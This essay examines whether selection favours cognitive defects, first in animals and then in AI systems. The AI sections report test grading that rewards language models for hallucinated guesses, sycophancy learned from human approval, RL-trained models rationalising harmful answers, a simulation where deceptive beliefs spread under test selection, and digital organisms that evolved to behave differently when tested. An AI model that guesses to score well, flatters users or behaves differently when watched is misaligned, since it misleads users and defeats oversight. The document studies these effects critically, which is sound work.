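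*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the lines differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations, and *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6% after four. In the original 2013 study, large-brained females did better on a learning task. But large-brained fish, particularly the males, had smaller guts, and the large-brained lines produced fewer offspring. In that laboratory, where food was plentiful and there were no predators, a smaller brain was apparently more advantageous.

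Healy and Rowe doubted that the experiment had linked larger brains to better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. But Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) later found, in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, that the large-brained lines also had more "proactive" personalities, which roughly means they were bolder and quicker to explore. This is a reason for caution, because a bold fish might do well in a learning test partly by approaching the apparatus sooner.

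The benefit of a large brain can also differ between the sexes. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better among predators, but brain size made no difference to males. For a female, a larger brain might be worth having fewer offspring per brood in a river full of predators, but not in one without them.

### Domesticated animals

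Domesticated animals usually have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives. The standard explanation is that farmers protect and feed them, so they have less need of the abilities supported by brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. The size of the difference depends heavily on which animals researchers compare. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* reported, based on 92 skulls, that pigs' brains were 18% smaller than those of wild boars, whereas earlier work had reported 30% to 40%. *The Australian dingo* describes a study in which wolves' brains were 29.8% heavier than poodles' and those of first-generation hybrids were in between, which suggests that much of the difference is inherited.

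Feral pigs in Australia have evolved smaller brains since their ancestors escaped from farms, which the pig study attributes to drought and scarce food. If protection from danger explains smaller brains, one might expect escaped animals to evolve larger ones again. The pigs are also evidence that the energy a brain uses can limit its size, since a hungry animal may not find enough food to sustain a larger brain, even one that would otherwise help it.

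There are reasons not to treat domestication as an experiment in reducing animals' intelligence. *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* reports that the dog is not the only relative of the wolf with a small brain, and cautions that recent breeding may have produced traits that early domestication did not. Breeding pigs for meat can also lower their relative brain size by making their bodies bigger. *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens* notes that some parts of the brain are larger in certain domesticated birds, including homing pigeons. Brain size is also only a rough guide to ability. For example, nobody could tell from the weight of a sheepdog's brain that it understands human gestures a wolf may ignore.

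### Mistakes with unequal costs

An animal hears a rustle in the grass, which may be a predator or the wind. Fleeing from the wind wastes some energy, but an animal that ignores a predator may die. In 2000, Martie Haselton and David Buss gave the name *error management* to the theory that selection favours the less harmful kind of mistake, even when this makes mistakes more frequent.

Let p be the probability that the rustle is a predator, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Both costs are in lost offspring, compared with making the right choice. Fleeing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying has an expected cost of pM. Fleeing is therefore better when

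pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above

1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%.

Suppose the animal hears 100 rustles, each with a 2% chance of being a predator. If it always flees, it makes about 98 mistakes and loses 98 in total. If it always stays, it makes only about two mistakes but loses 198, so it does better by always fleeing, even though it is wrong nearly every time.

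The theory offers possible explanations for several human biases. People judge that an approaching sound will arrive sooner than it does, and they overestimate the chance that food is contaminated. Haselton and Buss predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, because a missed opportunity to reproduce reduced ancestral men's reproductive success more than a wasted courtship did. They predicted that women would underestimate men's interest in commitment, because being abandoned with a child was very harmful. Some evidence supports both predictions. However, nobody has measured how much these mistakes harmed people's ancestors, and a theorist who already knows the direction of a bias can easily think of harms that would have led selection to favour it.

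### Caution without false belief

The formula gives a rule for when to flee, which an animal can follow without holding a false belief. An animal that correctly puts the chance of a predator at 2% and flees at anything above 1% does just as well as one that is convinced a predator is there. McKay and Dennett give the example of looking both ways before crossing an empty road. People look because they believe a car might be coming, even if they don't believe one is, and because looking takes almost no effort.

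The same reply applies to an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, which a commenter recounts on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog. A prey animal sees a predator as 20 feet away when it is really 30 feet away, and survives because it runs sooner. It would survive equally well if it saw the distance correctly and ran at 30 feet.

Accurate belief also has an advantage when the losses from errors change. Suppose a bird is sitting on eggs that will get cold if it leaves, which raises the loss caused by a false alarm from 1 to 33. The threshold for leaving rises to 33 ÷ (33 + 99) = 25%, so a bird that knows the chance of a predator is 2% stays on its nest. A bird that is sure it has heard a predator leaves, at an expected loss of about 32, compared with 2 for staying. To match the accurate bird, the second bird's beliefs about the same rustle would have to depend on whether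 it had eggs.

McKay and Dennett add that a false signal inside an animal tends to lose its effect. They imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast to get its owner out of bed. The trick fails once the owner works it out. Similarly, people who wear glasses that turn the visual world upside down blunder at first but act almost normally within days. A lasting bias therefore needs a part of the brain that can't check the signal against other information.

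A false belief must therefore have some advantage over a cautious rule. It may have been easier to evolve. Selection works on existing variation, and a brain may have no way of storing a 2% chance and comparing it with a threshold. The political scientist Dominic Johnson, replying to McKay and Dennett, partly relies on this argument to defend belief in gods as adaptive. He argues that once people had language, anyone who cheated risked being reported to the whole group, so people benefited from overestimating the chance of being caught. People could already think about other minds, and Johnson argues that believing in a watchful god was a small step from there.

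The evidence for Johnson's hypothesis is mixed. In one experiment, researchers casually told students that someone had recently seen the ghost of a dead graduate student in the testing room, and these students were less willing to cheat on a computer task. But the researchers didn't record who believed in ghosts. A student might feel uneasy in a haunted room without believing that it is haunted, just as people tremble on a glass floor they know is safe. Sperber (*Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, 2009) points out that people get most of their false beliefs from other people, and argues that few if any of these are adaptations.

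### Positive illusions

McKay and Dennett rejected most of the false beliefs they considered as adaptive, including delusions and placebo effects. They accepted only *positive illusions*, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or one's family. Most people consider themselves better-than-average drivers, including people who have been hospitalised after an accident. In one study, 95% of people judged their partner more favourably than the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and humour.

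These beliefs might affect the body directly, which a rule of action can't do. McKay and Dennett's main evidence is a study of gay men in the late 1980s who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year before. Two thirds of them died before the study ended. Those who accepted their situation realistically typically died nine months earlier than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for age, symptoms and several other differences. A calmer body may cope better with illness, and a person can't easily get that calm from a policy of acting as if they will recover.

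Several replies disputed this evidence. David Sloan Wilson and Steven Jay Lynn cited a nine-year study of more than a thousand patients with head and neck cancer, in which hopeful patients lived no longer than the others. Justin Kruger and colleagues questioned whether positive illusions are normal, since people also underestimate themselves in many ways. Some beliefs that look like illusions can also be accurate. If a few drivers are terrible and the rest are fairly good, most drivers are better than average.

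The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that living longer is not the same as leaving more descendants. A dying person who is being fed by relatives might do more for the family's genes by dying sooner. She also asked why evolution would compensate for weak motivation with a false belief when it could have produced stronger motivation. Her second objection is good but not decisive, because evolution often patches one part of an animal instead of redesigning another.

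Another philosopher, Keith Frankish, doubted that positive illusions are beliefs. People may adopt a hopeful view because it helps them, as a lawyer may work on the assumption that a client is innocent. He suggested testing this by paying people for accurate judgements of themselves. If their opinions became more modest as the reward grew, they had probably been using the flattering view without fully believing it.

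A false belief might also help an animal learn. Gjersoe and Hood (2009), in *On the adaptive advantage of always being right*, propose that children benefit from excessive confidence in their theories. When children are asked to balance blocks, some with a hidden weight at one end, four-year-olds succeed by trying each block separately. Six-year-olds fail because they are sure everything balances in the middle. Eight-year-olds have the same theory but allow for exceptions. Gjersoe and Hood argue that a child has to commit to a simple theory before the theory's failures can be surprising and informative. The experiment shows that the mistake comes before the better theory, but it doesn't show that a child who held the simple theory more tentatively would learn more slowly.

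Haselton and Buss also suggested that a man who wrongly believes a woman is interested in him may act with more confidence, which may make her interested. McKay and Dennett found this more promising than Haselton and Buss's other arguments because the belief works by changing someone else's behaviour.

### Self-deception

In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception can evolve because it helps animals deceive others. Animals gain by deceiving each other, so selection favours those that detect deception. Liars give themselves away by small signs of nervousness or guilt. An animal that doesn't know it is lying won't show these signs, so selection may favour hiding the truth from the part of the mind that deals with others.

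A deceiver that believes its own lie may be more persuasive, but it no longer knows the truth. Suppose a successful lie about where food is hidden is worth 10 units. A liar that knows the truth persuades others half the time and gains 5 units on average. One that believes the lie persuades them 80% of the time and gains 8, but may look for food in the wrong place. Selection favours self-deception here only if such mistakes lose the deceiver less than 3 units on average. Self-deception is therefore more plausible for beliefs that seldom guide the deceiver's search for food or safety, such as its opinion of its own generosity.

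McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for the theory, and some preliminary evidence against it. In an experiment by McKay and others, groups of strangers talked briefly and then played an anonymous game in which each could cooperate with or cheat the others. Afterwards, each player could choose one partner with whom to double the stakes. Players who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception were less likely to be chosen. Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton replied that the theory concerns the mild self-flattery that almost everyone shows, and that they would expect extreme self-deceivers to arouse suspicion. If they are right, a proper test has to compare ordinary self-flatterers with people who are completely honest about themselves, and there are few such people.

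### Overconfidence in contests

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; final version 2011) models contests in which two animals can each claim a resource or leave it alone. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, the fight harms both, and the stronger one wins the resource. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is. Each claims the resource if it thinks it is the stronger, and some overestimate their own strength.

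A simplified case shows how overconfidence can pay. Let r be the value of the resource and c the cost of a fight. The rival claims the resource with probability q, and the animal has a probability w of winning if they fight. Claiming it is worth more than walking away when

(1 − q)r + q(wr − c) > 0, which means r ÷ c > q ÷ (1 − q + qw).

Suppose the animal would win only a quarter of its fights and the rival claims the resource 80% of the time. The right-hand side is then 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 2. If the resource is worth more than twice the cost of a fight, the animal should claim it, even though it would probably lose a fight. Under the model's rule, an animal that knows it is probably weaker walks away, while one that wrongly thinks it is stronger claims the resource.

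*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) summarises the two conditions under which overconfidence may be an advantage. Animals must be uncertain about their opponents' real strength, and the prize must be sufficiently larger than what an animal loses by fighting. Without uncertainty, a weaker animal would know when it was about to lose a fight. Rivals' behaviour also matters. If every rival makes a claim, the resource in the example has to be worth more than four times what an animal loses by fighting.

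The model has the same weakness as the argument from unequal mistakes. It ties action to belief by assuming that an animal makes a claim only if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. An animal that knew it would lose three fights in four, but followed the rule "claim anything worth more than twice the harm from a fight", would do just as well as the overconfident one. The model is therefore a good reason to expect selection to favour bold claims, but a weaker reason to expect false beliefs. Rivals in the model can't see confidence, so they don't react to it. If they could, and a confident manner made them back down, overconfidence would have an advantage that a bold rule might lack.

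### The advantage of being unable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a person can gain power over others by losing the ability to do something. For example, two drivers might head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who swerves alone loses face, counted here as 1 point, and the other driver gains 1. If they crash, each loses 100. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must choose between losing 1 and losing 100, and swerves.

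Cognitive limits can work in the same way. Schelling observed that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an opponent who is too unintelligent to understand it. But an opponent who does understand it may have to give in. This is a stronger case for a real limit than the arguments about caution or boldness, because a rule of never giving in may not convince others, who may suspect that a driver who still has a steering wheel will use it at the last moment.

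The advantage depends on what others can see and do. The second driver has to notice the missing wheel in time to swerve. If both drivers throw their wheels away at once, they crash. The limit must also be hard to fake. McKay and Dennett describe a similar problem with harmless animals that look like poisonous ones. Predators avoid them while they are rare, but as they become common, predators learn that the warning colours often don't indicate poison. If many animals pretended not to understand threats, rivals would start to test them, and those that really didn't understand would suffer most.

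These requirements make strategic inability much easier to imagine in people than in most animals. An animal that can't recognise a threat gains nothing from this inability if its rivals treat it like every other member of its species. It could gain if the inability were so common that rivals had evolved to expect it, but then an individual without the inability would benefit from their caution too, so selection would no longer favour the inability for this reason.

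### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The arguments so far concern particular beliefs. Donald Hoffman, a psychologist who studies vision, and several colleagues argue much more broadly that evolution favours perceptions that don't show the world as it is. They support this claim with a theorem in Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2020), *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*.

The theorem compares two strategies for choosing between things that an animal perceives. The "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of the world behind each perception and picks the option for which that state is worth more. The "fitness-only" strategy picks the option with the highest expected payoff, without estimating the state of the world.

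Suppose an animal can eat a red berry or a yellow one. Red berries come from three species. The most common makes up 40% of them and is worth 10 points, while the other two make up 30% each and are worth nothing. Yellow berries are always worth 6 points. An animal using the truth strategy identifies the red berry as the most common species, expects 10 points and eats it, but gets an average of only 0.4 × 10 = 4. An animal using the fitness-only strategy eats the yellow berry and gets 6.

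Prakash and colleagues then consider all possible ways of assigning payoffs and initial probabilities to states of the world. They prove that the fitness-only strategy does strictly better with a probability of at least

(n − 3) ÷ (n − 1),

where n is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. With 10 perceptions, this is 78%, and with 100 it is 98%.

The obvious objection is that the losing strategy is a poor version of seeing the truth, because it discards everything except its best guess. An animal that knew the proportions of the three red species and used them to calculate the average payoff would also choose the yellow berry and get 6. The fitness-only strategy has to reflect the same proportions, whether the animal learns them or evolution has built them into its tastes. The theorem therefore shows that acting on the most probable state alone is a mistake, as does the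 example of the rustle in the grass.

Hoffman's side can reply that the fitness-only animal doesn't need to represent species, so it can have a simpler brain. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) compare perception to the icons on a computer's desktop. A blue icon helps someone open a file even though nothing inside the computer is blue, and hiding the circuits makes the computer easier to use. In the same way, perceptions that mark only what matters for fitness could save an animal time and energy. This is a better argument than the theorem, but it depends on those savings, and it is weaker if one perception has to serve many purposes.

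For example, suppose pools come in four equally common depths, numbered 1 to 4. For nesting, the two middle depths are worth 3 points each and the others nothing. For fishing, depths 1 to 4 are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. An animal can tell apart only two kinds of pool, and always chooses between one pool of each kind.

| Task | Sees "shallow" (1–2) or "deep" (3–4) | Sees "middling" (2–3) or "extreme" (1 and 4) |
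|---|---|---|
| Nesting | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| Fishing | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |

The animal that sees pools as middling or extreme has perceptions tuned to the value of a nest. It does much better if it only nests, but worse overall if more than 60% of its choices are about fishing. An animal that uses its sense of depth for fishing, nesting, drinking and escaping has more reason to perceive depth itself. The example also shows that perceptions tuned to fitness needn't be false. "Middling" accurately describes a pool of depth 2, even though it puts pools in unusual groups.

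The theorem also counts every possible set of payoffs equally, including very strange ones. In nature, similar states of the world usually have similar payoffs. Slightly deeper water, for example, is usually only slightly better or worse for fishing. Chollet made the same point about the No Free Lunch theorem, which also averages over problems that hardly ever occur.

A last difficulty is that the conclusion may undermine the evidence for evolution itself. Hoffman argues that even space and time may be features of our perception and not of the world. But people discovered evolution by looking at fossils, finches and peas. If perception were unreliable about everything, that evidence would be unreliable too, and there would be less reason to apply the theorem to human beings. Prakash and colleagues can reply that they assume perception estimates an objective world only to show that this assumption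 leads to problems. That defends their logic, but it leaves them little basis for saying how human perception evolved.

### Selected for or only carried along

The existence of a weak or biased mind in nature doesn't show that selection favoured the weakness. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained why in 1984 using a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes and shelves with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the lowest level. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because size, not colour, determines which balls fit through the holes.

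Breeding experiments show that selecting for one trait can easily change others. Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies for brain size and found that their personality changed too. *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition* reports that breeding red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people also changed their brains and their memory for frightening events. Someone who didn't know the birds' history might conclude that breeders had selected for the change in memory.

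The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that positive illusions, such as a flattering view of oneself, could be a side effect of how human memory searches for things, even if they are also useful. People look for evidence that supports what they already think, whether about their own talents, the death penalty or an arbitrary rule in a laboratory task. Somebody whose parents praised them as a child may therefore go on noticing their successes and forgetting their failures. McKay and Dennett replied that a useful side effect can help to preserve the mechanism behind it, so the distinction between side effects and adaptations isn't always sharp. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the history of the illusions harder to establish, since they could have begun as a side effect and become useful later.

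To show that selection favoured a cognitive limit, and not just something that accompanied it, a study has to establish several things:

- **The limit is inherited.** Poor food can make an animal learn badly without any change in its genes. *Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites* distinguishes such effects of circumstances from inherited differences.
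- **The limit itself affects the number of surviving offspring.** Researchers have to change the ability while keeping body size, boldness and health as similar as possible, or measure these and allow for them.
- **It does so by the proposed route.** If the supposed benefit is saved energy, it should shrink when food is plentiful. If the benefit comes from rivals' reactions, it should disappear when rivals can't detect the limit.
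- **Chance isn't responsible.** In a small population, a trait can spread by luck, so separate populations under the same conditions should change in the same direction.
- **The ability didn't simply decay.** Harmful mutations accumulate in an ability that no longer matters, and it can decline although being worse at it brings no advantage.

None of the evidence on pigs and dogs meets all of these conditions. It is consistent with a saving of energy, but also with decay, larger bodies and selection for tameness. The evidence on positive illusions is even weaker, because the studies measure health, happiness or success rather than the number of descendants. They also can't separate the effects of a flattering belief from those of the good health or real talent that may have caused it.

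The fruit fly evidence comes closer, since Mery and Kawecki compared several selected populations with unselected ones under controlled conditions and found that flies with better learning were at a disadvantage. Showing that this disadvantage favours worse learning requires ending the selection for learning and observing what happens, as the wasp experiment did. Learning ability fell back towards its original level, and it fell further in lines where the researchers had stopped the selection completely than in lines where they had only weakened it. A small disadvantage would produce this kind of gradual decline, but the other measurements did not detect one, so it remains unclear how better memory might have harmed the wasps.

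## Selection for cognitive defects in artificial systems

Mery and Kawecki knew what they were selecting for because they chose which flies' eggs to keep. AI developers also choose what to keep, but at several stages and by different criteria, and only some of these stages resemble natural selection. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, evolution by natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal numbers of offspring.

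Evolutionary algorithms meet all three. A defect spreads in them if the programmer's scoring rule happens to favour candidates that have it.

Gradient training, which adjusts the weights of a single network, meets the conditions for selection only loosely. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task vary and its weights preserve the tendencies behind the successful ones, so behaviours within one model undergo a kind of selection. But evolution depends on useful mutations arising, whereas gradient training calculates which way to move every weight. Competing behaviours can also coexist, since one network can learn to be frank in reply to some prompts and flattering to others.

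Knowing less saves a network little computation. A guppy with a smaller brain needs less food, but a network of a given size usually does the same number of operations per token whether or not it knows any chemistry. Training therefore has no close counterpart to the energy savings that may explain small brains in animals, except where developers reward a model for thinking less before it answers.

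Choosing between whole models comes closest to animal breeding. A developer trains several versions, compares their test scores and releases one. Its successors inherit its design, much of its training data and sometimes its weights. Users then decide which models spread. Unlike flies, models come in small numbers, and each generation may differ greatly from the last. Developers can also notice that a test favours the wrong trait and replace the test.

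### Why a guess always pays

The clearest case of selection for a defect is *hallucination*, in which language models confidently state plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces these errors and that the usual tests then preserve them.

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts, before any further training, is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should be wrong about at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but whether that improves its score depends on how testers grade that answer.

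Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p if it answers, and 0 if it doesn't.

If one of a finite list of possible answers is right, the most likely one has a probability p above zero of being right, so answering always has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses a random date for each of 10,000 unknown birthdays scores about 27 points more than an honest model that abstains, but it also makes about 9,973 false statements, which don't lower its score.

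Kalai and colleagues propose that testers deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and state this rule in the question, where t is a chosen level of confidence. Answering then pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should not. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this case as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%.) The threshold has the same form as the one in error management, with both depending on the harm from a wrong answer relative to the gain from a right one.

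### Evidence that tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another model rates replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

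OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

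*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly under ordinary instructions, against 20.6% for o4-mini. When the researchers told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, had scored lower only because it guessed less, so an accuracy table would have penalised it for declining to answer without measuring its competence.

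These comparisons show that the scores favour guessing, but not that they caused any particular model to guess. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Ordinary grading directly favours a defect in how a model acts on its uncertainty, rather than false confidence itself, because a guess scores the same whether the model's confidence in it is low or high. Similarly, an animal can flee from a rustle without believing that a predator is there.

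### Tests of the remedy

The *Nature* paper also tested whether a change in grading would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard against hallucination. The safeguard has a model answer each question twice and decline if the answers conflict. The table gives average points per question, first under ordinary grading and then under a stated rule equivalent to deducting 1 point per error.

| Model | Ordinary grading | With the safeguard | Stated penalty | With the safeguard |
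|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every score under ordinary grading but raises every score when errors lose points. A developer who wanted to place high in the usual rankings would therefore leave it out. The four models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered far too many. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

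Other tests suggest that models often fail to follow such a rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question, including those from a very hard exam on which they were usually wrong. Every model's score on that exam improved when the researchers used its stated confidence and the correct threshold to decide which questions it should answer, but all ten models still averaged below zero at penalties of 10 or more. Their average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94%, so on this exam they were overconfident as well as bad at using their confidence to decide when to answer.

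A rise in the number of declined questions can also mislead a tester. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated confidence threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule should decline more. Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

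The prompt's wording matters for larger models too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

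None of this refutes Kalai and colleagues, because they want new grading rules to change which models developers build. A model selected under the old rules may well not follow a new one. Some evidence suggests that training can help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a method that trains models to follow a stated target while largely preserving their other abilities. Moon's attempt to train one 7-billion-parameter model was less successful, because the model didn't consistently follow thresholds absent from its training.

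### Training for approval

Many developers also train models on human judgements. People compare answers, a second network called a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, notes that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that reward models learn this preference. This training can therefore encourage bluffing even when no exam is involved.

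Selection can also favour agreement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that assistants trained on human feedback tend to give replies that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, which researchers call *sycophancy*. To see how this could arise, suppose that users state their opinion when they ask a question, that these opinions are right 80% of the time, and that users approve of every answer that agrees with them and no others. A model that always tells the truth wins approval 80% of the time, while one that repeats the user's opinion wins it every time, although a fifth of its answers are false.

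In this example, training rewards sycophancy only when the prompt reveals the user's opinion. Otherwise, the correct answer is the best prediction of what the user will approve of, so training still rewards accuracy. To test whether a model has kept the relevant knowledge, one can ask it the same question with and without a false opinion from the user. If it answers wrongly only when the opinion is stated, it has the knowledge but fails to use it. Users who check answers before rating them would weaken the pressure toward sycophancy, but only on questions they can check.

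### Reasoning towards a fixed answer

Rewarding particular conclusions may also affect the reasoning that leads to them. Psychologists call reasoning *motivated* when a person starts with a desired conclusion, emphasises the points in its favour and downplays the rest. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether reinforcement learning produces something similar in Llama 3 8B, a small language model that they trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

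The researchers trained separate copies of the model in five settings. One copy earned rewards for complying with harmful requests. The other four advised on choices between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, and each earned rewards for recommending one of the two options. Their rewards also depended on the format of the reply, but not on the quality of the reasoning. In every round, the model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and training made the best one more likely and the worst one less likely.

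After each of ten training rounds, Howe and Carroll gave the model principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned. A copy that had learned to recommend immediate rewards, for example, had to consider long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and reinterpreted them more. One wrote that it might not even need the item in a year. Another wrote that a racist essay would help society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Howe and Carroll also had the original Llama 3 8B check whether answers followed the principles. When it saw such reasoning, it sometimes accepted answers that it had rejected without it.

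The effect appeared both in models trained to prefer safe options and in models trained to prefer risky ones, so it doesn't depend on which preference the model had learned. The measurements are less certain. Another language model rated how genuine the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, and the two scores matched on 27 and were within a point on 46. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and tested on about 60 prompts per setting.

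The main prompt also told most of the models to state what they thought was the right answer before they worked through the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. With a stricter prompt, the models complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell during training.

In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* a conclusion and selection *of* whatever reasoning came with it. Whether the models became worse at reasoning in general is less clear. Howe and Carroll didn't test whether the trained models could still recognise another model's bad arguments. If the models could, the training had changed how they used this ability without removing it.

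### Copying beliefs in proportion to test scores

All of these experiments follow a single model through training or testing. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) instead simulates a population of models in which testers decide which ones leave successors.

Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers. The *signal* is how much the belief helps on the test, and the *value* is how much good or harm it does in the world. A parameter ρ sets how closely the two numbers agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A model's fitness, F, is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions bring out. The next generation consists of copies, and each copy's parent is a given model with a probability proportional to

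e^(βF),

where β is the strength of selection. In some versions, copying also replaces a few beliefs at random. Value has no influence on copying except through its correlation with signal.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it has a positive signal and a negative value. When the numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, the share of such beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. With ρ at 0, selection raised the average share to 34.7%. It can't be expected to go above about half, because the test favours a positive signal and half the beliefs with a positive signal are harmful. With ρ at 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. The strength of selection made little difference to the outcome and mostly affected how fast the population got there.

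In a second set-up, beliefs came from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. When the deceptive group made up 10% of the initial pool, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Eicher finds this rise troubling, but the true starting share of deceptive beliefs was probably well above 10%. The 31.8% includes any belief that combines a positive signal with a negative value, and some beliefs in the neutral group fit that description from the start because the group is centred close to zero on both measures.

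Mutation made the test more misleading. Under strong selection, it raised the average test score from 0.698 to 0.962. In the versions with mutation, the models' test scores kept rising as selection became stronger, but their average value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher then let the testers respond. Changing only the questions, to target common deceptive beliefs, lowered the average value. Making the signal a better guide to value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both measures with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points and raised the average value. Eicher concludes that the combination also improved test scores, but the paper's results show no significant change (p = 0.554). The success was also partly built into the setup, because the combination includes a test that steadily improves, and a poor test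 had caused most of the problem.

The simulation contains no language models. Its beliefs don't interact, each model holds a fixed number of them, and every tester applies the same standard. "Value" means benefit rather than truth, so a belief that counts as deceptive could still be accurate. If value is read as accuracy, the arithmetic stays the same and the simulation roughly represents rewarded guessing, in which a habit that raises scores spreads whether or not it makes answers more reliable. The simulation shows what happens when copying depends on an imperfect score, but not how imperfect real tests are.

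### Selecting for low scores

A developer might try to stunt a system by keeping only the variants that do badly at something dangerous. An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria shows how this can go wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, describes the experiment.

Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for computing time. He wanted to prevent mutations from speeding up their copying. Whenever a mutant appeared, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds in the main population stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop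 copying when they received them.

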